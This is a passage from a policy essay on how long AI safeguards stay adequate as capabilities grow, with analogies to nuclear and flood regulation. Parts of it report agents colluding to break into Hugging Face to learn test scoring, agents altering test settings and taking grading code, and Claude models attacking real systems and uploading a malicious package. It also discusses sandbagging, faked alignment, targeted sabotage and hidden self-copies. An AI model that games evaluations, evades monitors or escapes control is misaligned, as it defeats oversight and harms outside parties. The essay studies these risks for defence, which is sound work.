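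Benchmarks may also overstate how well models do ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on tasks inside those companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the faster rate. This gap is a good reason not to treat a 24-hour horizon as the ability to do any three days of office work. It is less reassuring about misuse, because attackers can choose the tasks that models do best and can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

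Harm also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to ability. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of control system takes an expert 12 hours. Doubling the horizon from 2 hours to 4 would make little difference to that danger, but doubling it from 8 hours to 16 might increase it a lot.

### How long a margin lasts

The growth rate is still useful for estimating when a safeguard will face models it was not built for. Take a safeguard that works for models up to m times as capable as today's, on some agreed scale, and let capability double every d months. After t months, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The margin runs out when that factor equals m, which gives

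t = d × log₂(m)

A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts eight months if capability doubles every four months and 14 months if it doubles every seven. Enlarging the margin adds little time, since going from fourfold to eightfold adds only one doubling, which is another four or seven months.

The same formula, turned round, gives the growth that a developer must allow for while it builds something: m = 2^(t/d).

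| Time needed to build the protection | Growth in capability, four-month doubling | Growth in capability, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

These figures are for the day the protection starts operating. If it takes 24 months to build and must then last another 24, the developer must size it for 4,096 times today's level at the faster rate, or about 116 times at the slower one. The two results differ by a factor of 35, although both rates come from serious readings of the same short record.

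The rate of progress may change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. A fourfold margin that would have lasted 14 months at the old rate would last 7 months at double that rate, and about 5 to 11 months across METR's range.

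Even that is too generous if AI keeps speeding up its own development. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, 24 months would contain 8.7 doublings instead of 6, and the developer would have to plan for 415 times today's level instead of 64. This pattern cannot continue, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 40 months, so the developer has to guess when it will end, as with a flood risk that doubles every year.

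Others see less reason to expect continued acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, Anthropic may have reached the same improvement later. That would make runaway growth less likely, but even a single doubling of speed halves how long every previously set margin lasts.

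Defenders might speed up as well. The required margin depends only on the ratio of t to d, so if building time and doubling time both halve, the margin stays the same. Better models can help a developer write and test a new filter sooner, but they can do much less to speed up pouring concrete or vetting staff.

### Secure buildings for 2028 or 2029

The draft standard for protecting model weights against states depends heavily on this kind of slow work. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to meet it by 2028 or 2029. The end of 2028 is 24 months from December 2026, and the end of 2029 is 36. If capability doubles every four months, models would have 64 times today's capability if the buildings opened at the end of 2028, and 512 times if they opened at the end of 2029. If it doubles every seven months, the figures would be 11 and 35 times. Even in the six months that the draft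 allows for switching the protection on, capability would nearly triple at the faster rate.

Shielding and a physical cap on outgoing data do not weaken just because the model is more capable, so the builders do not need walls 64 times as thick. But growth does change the value of the weights and the skill of anyone trying to get them out, which may include the model. A company therefore has to choose these physical measures for the strongest adversary it can foresee, because it will have little chance to correct them later.

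Chips are an extreme case. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a company must approach chip makers while they are still designing the product if it wants to influence the design. But if a company can retrain a filter in two weeks, capability rises by only about 9 per cent in the meantime at the faster rate. It therefore makes sense to revise the filter often, while the building and the chips need a very generous envelope from the start.

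Collman and colleagues doubt that even the quick measures will be ready in time. They say developers make questionable assumptions about their ability to produce working safeguards for complex systems within months or years. A filter that takes two weeks to retrain may take much longer to get right if nobody yet knows how to detect the new danger.

### The assumption of smooth growth

The analysis so far is based on smooth growth in capability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explicitly make a related assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. They do not assume any limit on progress per month, since they think AI may greatly speed up research.

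Two parts of their plan depend on it. Developers can discover mistaken assumptions by testing as models improve, and they can prepare for the abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several scales of model and leave stronger ones for later. This is very close to a moving envelope. If it is sound, developers don't have to design safeguards today for an arbitrarily capable system.

It also suggests that developers should schedule revisions by inputs instead of by dates. Suppose that doubling the inputs never raises capability by more than 30 per cent. If a developer tests after every doubling and keeps a 30 per cent margin, capability will stay within that margin between tests, whether the doubling takes a year or a month. But METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a single time-horizon evaluation. If inputs doubled every two weeks, the developer would receive results for a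 model it had already surpassed, even though capability grew smoothly with inputs.

If the next model is suddenly j times as capable as the last, a margin of m will last d × log₂(m/j), where d is the capability doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, a threefold jump cuts the time left in a fourfold margin from 8 months to 1.7, and a fivefold jump exhausts the margin at once. Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case of a single step from chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think it very likely that developers would have failed to foresee some major problem in that case.

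Developers might also be slow to recognise a jump. Collman and colleagues point out that highly capable models may deliberately do badly in tests, so the results are least reliable after a dramatic leap, when they matter most.

Progress so far mostly supports Shah and colleagues. The breaks that Epoch AI and nostalgebraist describe are changes in how fast models improve, not sudden jumps in capability. But if gw is right about the loss data, OpenAI's researchers improved their methods gradually for two years, and the benefit arrived within a few months once the company could use those methods in a large training run. Someone tracking research effort would have seen steady inputs followed by a surge in results.

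A particular dangerous ability can also jump while general capability rises smoothly. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the attack 11 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 95 per cent raises the completion rate to 60 per cent. A score averaged over single steps would show a modest improvement, and the developer would find the larger one only by testing the whole attack.

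### Planning the revisions in advance

Engineers in other industries usually write a safety case before a system enters service and rarely update it afterwards, because each update is slow and expensive. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose partly automating the updates. They write the argument in a form that software can check for consistency and attach measurable indicators to its claims, two methods borrowed from self-driving cars. They demonstrate the system on a safety case about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

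For example, a developer might claim that its filters stop all but one in 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack. If testers succeeded three times in 1,000, the software would flag that claim and every conclusion that rests on it. Staff would then know which part of the argument to repair, without waiting for the next annual review. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be correct, particularly for the most severe risks. Indicators can only detect the failure of assumptions that someone has written down.

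Flood planners have more experience of revising a design when a preset trigger is reached. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers London and the land downstream, sets out alternative sequences of works rather than relying on a single forecast of sea-level rise. The agency monitors the sea, the defences and other indicators, and decides when it must choose between the alternatives by allowing for the time construction takes. It expects to decide the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 so that the new arrangement is in place by 2070. After a ten-year review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

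The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for building. If a defence is adequate for 1 metre of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year and a replacement takes 30 years, the agency must act when the rise reaches 70 centimetres, which is easy to observe. The real plan uses more detailed projections.

With exponential growth, the developer has to divide the limit to find the trigger instead of subtracting from it, which puts the trigger much further below the limit. Suppose a safeguard is adequate until the time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and its replacement takes 24 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, the developer must start when it is 160/64, or 2.5 hours, a level Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed in 2025. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger is about 15 hours. For a replacement that takes only six months,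 the trigger at the faster rate is 57 hours, which is beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. Triggers therefore suit safeguards that can be replaced quickly, provided that the measurements keep up, but a developer has to start replacing slower ones while the danger still looks remote.

Pachocki has proposed an arrangement that avoids this race. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard, however long that took.

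Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Comparing companies would also be difficult. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that scores depend on the training data and on how each model splits up text. A workable limit would probably need several measures, and companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as adequate monitoring.

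### When revision becomes relaxation

A developer that can revise a limit can also loosen it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example, because the company publishes its changes to the policy and critics have compared the versions.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined safety levels partly by what models could do. Anthropic later found that its tests could not establish the fixed buffer below each threshold. In October 2024, it replaced the buffer with a requirement to argue that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", and extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. A longer interval leaves time for more careful tests, but if capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three.

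By March 2025 the safety levels referred to sets of protective measures instead of model abilities. Anthropic still promised to pause if it could not provide the protection a model required, but it had dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause. In May it narrowed its rule on insiders. Since version 3 of the policy, in 2026, the company has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

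Anthropic dropped the buffer because its measurements were too imprecise, which an engineer would accept as a reason to redesign a test. It justified weakening its commitment to pause differently, and argued that less careful developers would set the pace of development if it paused. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's own models are safe.

Collman and colleagues, who reviewed the March 2025 version, thought the new definition of the safety levels was an improvement and liked the requirement to argue that a threshold was still far away. But they were concerned that the pause plan was missing, partly because no other company's framework had contained one, and argued that competition gives companies a strong incentive to play down their risks.

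Anthropic's policy has become stricter in some respects. The company now has to report on overall risk, and in November it declared its threshold for automated AI research met before any released model had reached it. The record as a whole does not show Anthropic simply loosening its thresholds whenever a model gets close to them. But its promises about stopping, which would have burdened it the most, have become weaker.

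One possible check would be to apply each new rule to past models. If the new rule would have allowed a model that the old one would have stopped, the company would have to justify the difference by explaining what it had learned about the danger, and a change in what competitors are doing would not count. A company could still relax its policy, but it would be harder to present a concession to competition as a technical improvement.

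### Safety arguments that expire

Some safety arguments weaken even if nobody changes the policy. One is the argument that a model cannot cause serious harm because it lacks the necessary skill, which Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case. Such an argument can be sound when a developer makes it and false a year later.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misaligned models depends largely on this kind of argument. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

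The conclusion offers reassurance about the July models but little about their successors. About three months passed between the date of the claim and the review. If capability doubles every four months, it rises by nearly 70 per cent in that time. Nobody has said how much more capable a model would have to be before the argument failed. If the argument failed at four times the capability, that would happen in March 2027 at the faster rate and in September 2027 at the slower one. A review of this kind should therefore come with an expiry date, or at least a level of capability above which readers should stop relying on it. By then, the developer would need a different argument, based on safeguards that work against a capable and uncooperative model.

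Outsiders also need to be able to tell when an argument has expired. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe many of them in general terms, but a reader who wants to know how long the conclusions will hold still has to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

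### Who would approve the changes

Each American developer currently decides when to change its own framework. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

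The bills differ in how much they would leave to the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies would presumably keep writing their own limits, though the regulator could step in against a particular model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A company could still loosen its framework, but it would have to convince the regulator that its next model was safe to release. The approval requirement would not by itself cover models kept for internal use, such as one that does the company's research.

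The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see a change in practice before anyone announced it. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In the margin formula, this would lengthen d, whereas most safeguards policy tries to shorten t or enlarge m. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Capability would grow about 23-fold in that time if it doubled every four months, and 6-fold if it doubled every seven, so the evaluators would begin work on models far more capable than those Congress had in mind when it wrote the law.

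## What should happen when the envelope is exceeded?

A model or an attacker will sometimes exceed the envelope before anyone has acted, however often the developer revises it. When planning for such cases, nuclear regulators mostly start from what a plant has lost, such as its electricity, and focus less on what caused the loss.

### Planning for a plant without power

The IAEA divides design extension conditions, the accidents just beyond the design basis, into two kinds. In the first, equipment fails in ways the design basis did not allow for, but the fuel stays largely intact. In the second, the core melts, and the aim is to keep the radioactive material inside the containment building. Designers have to plan for a melted core even after making one very unlikely, because the IAEA does not accept low probability as a reason to stop looking for ways to protect the building. By the same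 reasoning, an AI developer that trusts its safeguards would still need a plan for their failure.

The equipment for these accidents should share as little as possible with the equipment that has already failed. If one cause could stop all the emergency generators, for example, designers should add another source of alternating current that the same cause would not affect.

After Fukushima, the NRC gave American plants a set of orders, and it made them a general rule with *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires plant owners to assume that a natural event has cut off all alternating current and the normal route for getting rid of heat. They need a strategy for keeping the core and the spent fuel cool and the containment working across the whole site at once, with outside help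 for as long as the plant needs it. They also need guidelines for a fire or explosion that destroys a large part of the plant.

The same plan for a loss of power can serve for an earthquake, a flood or a cause that nobody predicted, provided that the backup equipment survives. This partly answers the objection that no list of dangers is complete. An AI developer could likewise assume that its filters have stopped working, or that its monitor has missed everything for a week, and ask what protection would remain. Applying the approach to AI is an inference from nuclear practice, and it works only for the functions that the developer knows it depends on.

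Much of the backup equipment is portable. The IAEA wants new plants to have features that let staff bring in equipment to restore electricity, remove heat from the containment and top up the water over the spent fuel. Bringing it in takes time, so designers should not rely on it in the first stage of an accident. They have to show that staff can restore a function before its loss does serious harm, with time to spare. For instance, if batteries last eight hours and staff need five to connect a generator, the margin is three hours. Designers also have to consider that every reactor on the site may need help at the same time.

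The American rule has weak points. Owners have to protect the backup equipment only against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's design basis, although the equipment is meant for worse ones. According to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, the commissioners also removed a requirement for drills or exercises from the final rule, though the agency's guidance still includes them in one acceptable way to comply. Staff may take much longer than five hours to carry out a plan they have never practised.

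### Looking for the cliff edge

The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires designs that avoid cliff-edge effects, in which slightly worse conditions cause a sudden large loss. In draft guidance on natural hazards, the IAEA recommends looking for cliff edges by assuming a hazard above the design level and checking how much margin is left. If nobody can estimate how often such a hazard would occur, designers add a margin to the design level without assigning a frequency to the result. This part of the method therefore does not need a stable record of past hazards either.

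AI companies may have cliff edges in their monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer oversees the AI agents that write its code. Automated monitors read the agents' work and pass a few suspicious cases to people. Where the documents give a delay, a person sees a case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, and people review only tens of cases a week.

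Suppose staff can stop an agent 30 minutes after its first suspicious action, and the agent needs 36 minutes to do serious damage. If a new model needs a fifth less time, about 29 minutes, staff will be too late every time, even though no part of the monitoring has broken and the model is only slightly faster.

The number of alerts can have a similar effect. Reviewers who can read 50 alerts a week keep up when 48 arrive, but when 55 arrive, the unread pile grows by five a week. After 20 weeks, a new alert has to wait two weeks behind 100 others. A developer could find both cliff edges before releasing a model by testing its monitoring with faster agents and more alerts than it expects.

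### From a mismatch to a restart

Carlucci and colleagues go on to ask what a company should do about such a gap. They use the method of looking for unsafe control actions that Touzet and colleagues also recommend. One of the hazards on their list is that "safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model", and they derive three constraints from it:

1. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
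2. If they do not, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
3. If the mismatch has already caused losses, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate and repair the harm. It may resume only after validating the safeguards against the capability the model has shown.

An invented example shows what the second constraint might involve. A company's model makes 1,000 changes to its software each week, and the company assumes that one change in 1,000 contains sabotage. The monitor misses 5 per cent of planted sabotage in tests, so one harmful change should get through about every 20 weeks. With a new model, the monitor misses 30 per cent, so a harmful change should get through about every three weeks. Until it has a better monitor, the company could return to the old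 rate by limiting the new model to about 167 changes a week. But this calculation treats sabotage as random. A model could instead save its sabotage for the most important change, so the company would also have to keep the model away from the most sensitive code.

Revalidation should confirm that the repaired safeguard stops the attack that got through. Testers would also need to search again for other ways the new model might get past it, using the model's full abilities.

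The third constraint requires a halt only after losses have occurred, and Carlucci and colleagues do not distinguish reversible losses from irreversible ones. Waiting may be reasonable for damaged software, which a company can restore from a backup, but it is too late for irreversible losses. For those, it seems safer to halt as soon as the company finds a mismatch it cannot quickly correct.

Some of their other constraints would help make a halt possible. If agents act faster than people can intervene, the company must slow the agents down or hold back their work until the reviewers catch up. The company also must not depend on a model so heavily that it can't safely switch the model off. For example, a company that uses the same model to write its code and monitor its agents would lose its monitoring if it shut the model down.

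They also found that developers' public documents describe some ability to pause or restrict a model, or to replace it with a weaker one they trust, but don't name anyone responsible for ordering this. The documents do name an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have assigned responsibility for halting a model privately. Outsiders can't check this, though, and a company that has to work out who is in charge during an incident may lose the few minutes it has to act.

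Nuclear standards are clearer about how quickly to respond and what to do when a protection is missing. The IAEA requires safety systems to act automatically when a plant needs a prompt response, and allows designers to rely on operators only if the operators will have enough time to act. It also does not accept the remaining layers of protection as a reason to keep running a plant when one layer is missing. An AI developer that followed that rule would restrict its model when an output filter failed, even if every other safeguard still worked.

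### When a weakened claim is an incident

These steps can begin only after somebody recognises that the envelope has been exceeded. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a test based on the developer's safety case. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident.

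In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a law that would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Under the proposed law, the agency could coordinate a response across government, investigate the cause with access to the model, and require the developer to change its safeguards. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, says that each part of the proposal has a parallel in American rules for nuclear power, aviation or hazardous biological research.

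The main advantage of this definition is that an event can count as an incident even if it harms no one. Unlike a definition based on harm, it would cover a case where testers found that a developer's filters failed more often than the developer had claimed, so the agency would hear about the problem before anyone was hurt.

The proposal depends on developers making specific claims and writing down their assumptions. Events can't count as evidence against a vague claim, and developers wouldn't have to report the failure of an assumption they never wrote down. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, so the agency would probably need the power to reject a weak case.

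It is also unclear how much weakening of a claim should count as an incident. Apollo's definition refers to a situation that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim, but a small setback may weaken a claim without invalidating the case. If a developer claims that its filter stops all but one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and people make a million such requests, a filter that works as promised will let 1,000 through. No single one of these failures is evidence against the claim, so the developer would have to say in advance what failure rate, over how many attempts, would count as an incident.

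### Plans for losing control

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what companies and governments should do together if prevention fails. Several researchers have tried to fill parts of this gap, mostly for cases where humans lose control of AI.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises two early contributions that RAND published in 2025. Somani and colleagues set out a framework for emergency preparedness that stresses readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Boudreaux and colleagues outline the institutions that governments would need first. Both focus on preparing organisations, so they resemble the training and outside help in the American nuclear rule more than its pumps and generators.

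The playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sorts losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" one is permanent, and its main example is human extinction. The playbook concentrates on limiting where people use AI systems, which resources the systems can access and what permissions they have, because researchers still understand models' capabilities and inclinations poorly. It also calls for broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

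Stix and colleagues argue that society will almost certainly face a loss-of-control threat eventually if it gives AI systems enough access and ability, because software can malfunction even if researchers solve alignment. This is plausible, provided the annual chance of such a threat doesn't fall too quickly. A constant 1 per cent annual chance, like that of a 100-year flood, makes the event likely within a century. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. Their conclusion is still a good reason to plan, since nobody has shown that the chance will fall this quickly.

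Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed account of the response and distinguishes accidents from AI systems that resist control. In an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when share prices fall sharply. Against an AI system that resists control, officials would take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they were sure it had worked. These measures range from isolating one system to cutting networks and, at the extreme, shutting down electricity supplies.

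Even after a hostile system is contained, it might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to start again when the networks are restored. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, which he calls "threat neutralization", between containment and recovery. It serves roughly the same purpose as revalidation, but covers computers that the developer may not own or even know about.

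The most drastic measures are unsuitable for automation because false alarms could trigger them. A circuit breaker that checks conditions every hour and trips wrongly once in 10,000 checks would cause about nine false alarms in ten years. That rate is acceptable for one data centre that can restart in an hour, but it would be disastrous for a country's electricity supply. Gruetzemacher generally leaves decisions on that scale to the highest political authorities.

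Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specific scenarios in advance. Each plan would specify the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The public authority running the registry could find plans that conflict. For example, a developer might expect its cloud provider to cut off an account within ten minutes, while the provider's plan requires an approval that takes a day.

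Companies have little reason to build this capacity alone, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. Mengesha thinks that letting the organisations involved see the plans might improve coordination considerably, even without legal commitments. The registry would still cover only the scenarios its experts had thought of, and it would have to keep the plans from attackers, who would find them useful.

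The table separates the parts of this response that exist from those that remain proposals.

| Step | What exists | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Companies test new models and monitor their use | Apollo Research: an event counts if it weakens a safety claim |
| Restrict or strengthen | Companies can limit a model or use a weaker one | Mengesha: everyone involved files a plan in advance |
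| Halt | Companies have some ability to pause their own models | Gruetzemacher: circuit breakers that also work nationally and internationally |
| Report | California requires a report within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Ortega: a legal duty to notify an agency about threats to national security |
| Audit | Companies investigate and sometimes let outsiders do so | Apollo Research: an agency can investigate and require changes |
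| Resume | The company decides | Carlucci and colleagues: only after validation against the capability shown |

Most of the steps a company can take alone exist in some form, but most of those that would bind it or involve several organisations are proposals, such as the three bills in Congress.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

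The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but that assumption failed. A safety argument could have treated isolated agents as 1,200 individual attackers with limited skills. Once they could share what they had learned, they were more like one large team. A developer that had tested a single agent and found it couldn't break into a company would have learned little about what hundreds could do together.

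The agents' capabilities also mattered, since agents without the skill to attack a real company could have used the message board without doing much damage. The incident happened partly because isolation failed and partly because the agents could do more than the remaining safeguards could handle.

METR established the scale of the attack afterwards. Whatever first alerted OpenAI's staff, nothing stopped the agents before hundreds had joined the attack. An automatic limit on unexpected communication between agents might have stopped them sooner than any human reviewer could.

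In a related incident on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, according to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Carlucci and colleagues list a model's influence over the tools used to evaluate it as a separate hazard. Their remedy is to identify every safety assessment that used the affected tools, discard its conclusions and repeat it with independent tools. If the company only repaired the computers, it would still be relying on results that the agents might have altered.

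OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It began revising its safety framework and added monitoring, as Constantin reported in August. These changes fit the step of strengthening safeguards, but no regulator had to approve them before OpenAI resumed work. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

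### Claude and the open connection

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people might have installed it.

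The first false assumption was that the test computers could not reach the outside world. People had left the connection open, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. A less capable model would have had the same connection, although it might have done less with it. Stronger capability thresholds would not have corrected the mistake. A simple check before each test would have been more useful. A program would try to contact an outside address, and the test would start only if the attempt failed.

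The second assumption was about behaviour. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, which it judged misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A more careful model might have noticed that it was attacking a real company and stopped. The false instructions make the models' mistake easier to understand, but a safeguard that works only when the instructions are true offers little protection against a misconfiguration.

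Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself and published its analysis of the models' behaviour. Fixing the network should prevent the same intrusion but would not make the models more careful. If Anthropic had treated the incidents only as a networking error, it would have missed a problem that could appear in any test or job where a model has been told something untrue.

Under Apollo's definition, staff would have caught the misconfiguration early if Anthropic's safety case had included the claim that test computers were cut off from the internet. The open connection would have weakened that claim as soon as staff discovered it, even if no model had used the connection. Without a written claim about the network, staff would have noticed the incident only from the models' behavior.

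Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). All such tests depend on isolation, so one company's failure gives every other company a reason to check its own test computers. A shared reporting system could warn them within a day. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the kind of coordination Mengesha wants.

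All these break-ins happened during tests, which companies run partly to find out whether a model is safe to release. A developer therefore needs some protection against a model before knowing what the model can do. The developer could start by assuming the model is as capable as it could plausibly be, and relax that assumption as test results come in.

### Models kept inside the company

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

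The report describes what employees believe, so it does not show how far the safeguards fall short. If the employees are right, withholding the models is a form of the second constraint, because the companies have found a mismatch and restricted the models to fewer users, so customers without access cannot misuse them.

But staff may give a model more access than any customer would. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed internal use because agents there may be able to change the company's code, infrastructure and perhaps the systems that train and evaluate them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, which would make this arrangement permanent.

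A company that withholds a model should therefore treat internal use as a separate decision with its own envelope. It might let the model answer researchers' questions on a disconnected computer but not write code for its successor. If the company can't contain the model even during tests, restricting who can use it doesn't fix the mismatch, and halting the model is more cautious.

### One cause that defeats several layers

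The steps from detection to restart depend on something still working after the first safeguard fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to show how much it matters that safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions, which is no better than having a single safeguard.

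Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose the ten safeguards are independent except for one shared weakness, such as a sudden jump in capability, which has a 1 per cent chance of defeating them all. The total chance of failure is then about 1 per cent, or 100 million times what it would be if the safeguards were fully independent. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but one without it could reduce the risk tenfold, even if it also failed one time in ten.

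Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making models behave safely against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques that are easiest to add to current models, including training on human ratings, share nearly all their weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model learned to pretend to be aligned during training. Techniques that do not share these weaknesses tend to cost more or to produce less capable models. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and other protections around the model, which may fail for different reasons.

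The safeguards around a model can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues describe how busy staff might grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that rarely go off and spend less time on each review. Each change may be sensible alone, but all of them result from the same pressure for speed. If four independent checks each miss 10 per cent of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If pressure doubles each miss rate to 20 per cent, 16 in 10,000 get through, even though no check has failed outright.

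A new model can cause the same loss suddenly. Staff may have adjusted their monitoring to the old model's habits, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that swapping in a stronger model immediately creates a gap between what it can do and what the controls can handle. A careful developer would keep the new model's permissions low until it had retested every layer. It would also want at least one layer that doesn't depend on judging the model's words or behaviour, such as a physically disconnected network.

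### Losses that nobody can reverse

Every step after detection depends on the developer still controlling the model. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot restrict or halt the copies on other people's computers, or audit what those copies have done. It can withdraw its own copy and warn people, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can ignore the warning.

Nuclear designers have a stricter standard for accidents that leave no time to respond. They must "practically eliminate" any sequence that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material, which means showing that the sequence is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. A low calculated probability is not enough by itself. The IAEA prefers physical impossibility, and a designer who claims it cannot rely on moving equipment or on operators doing the right thing. In many reactors,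 for example, staff may be unable to close an open equipment hatch in the containment building before radioactive material escapes. The IAEA does not let designers rely on the building in that case, so they have to show that the core will not melt.

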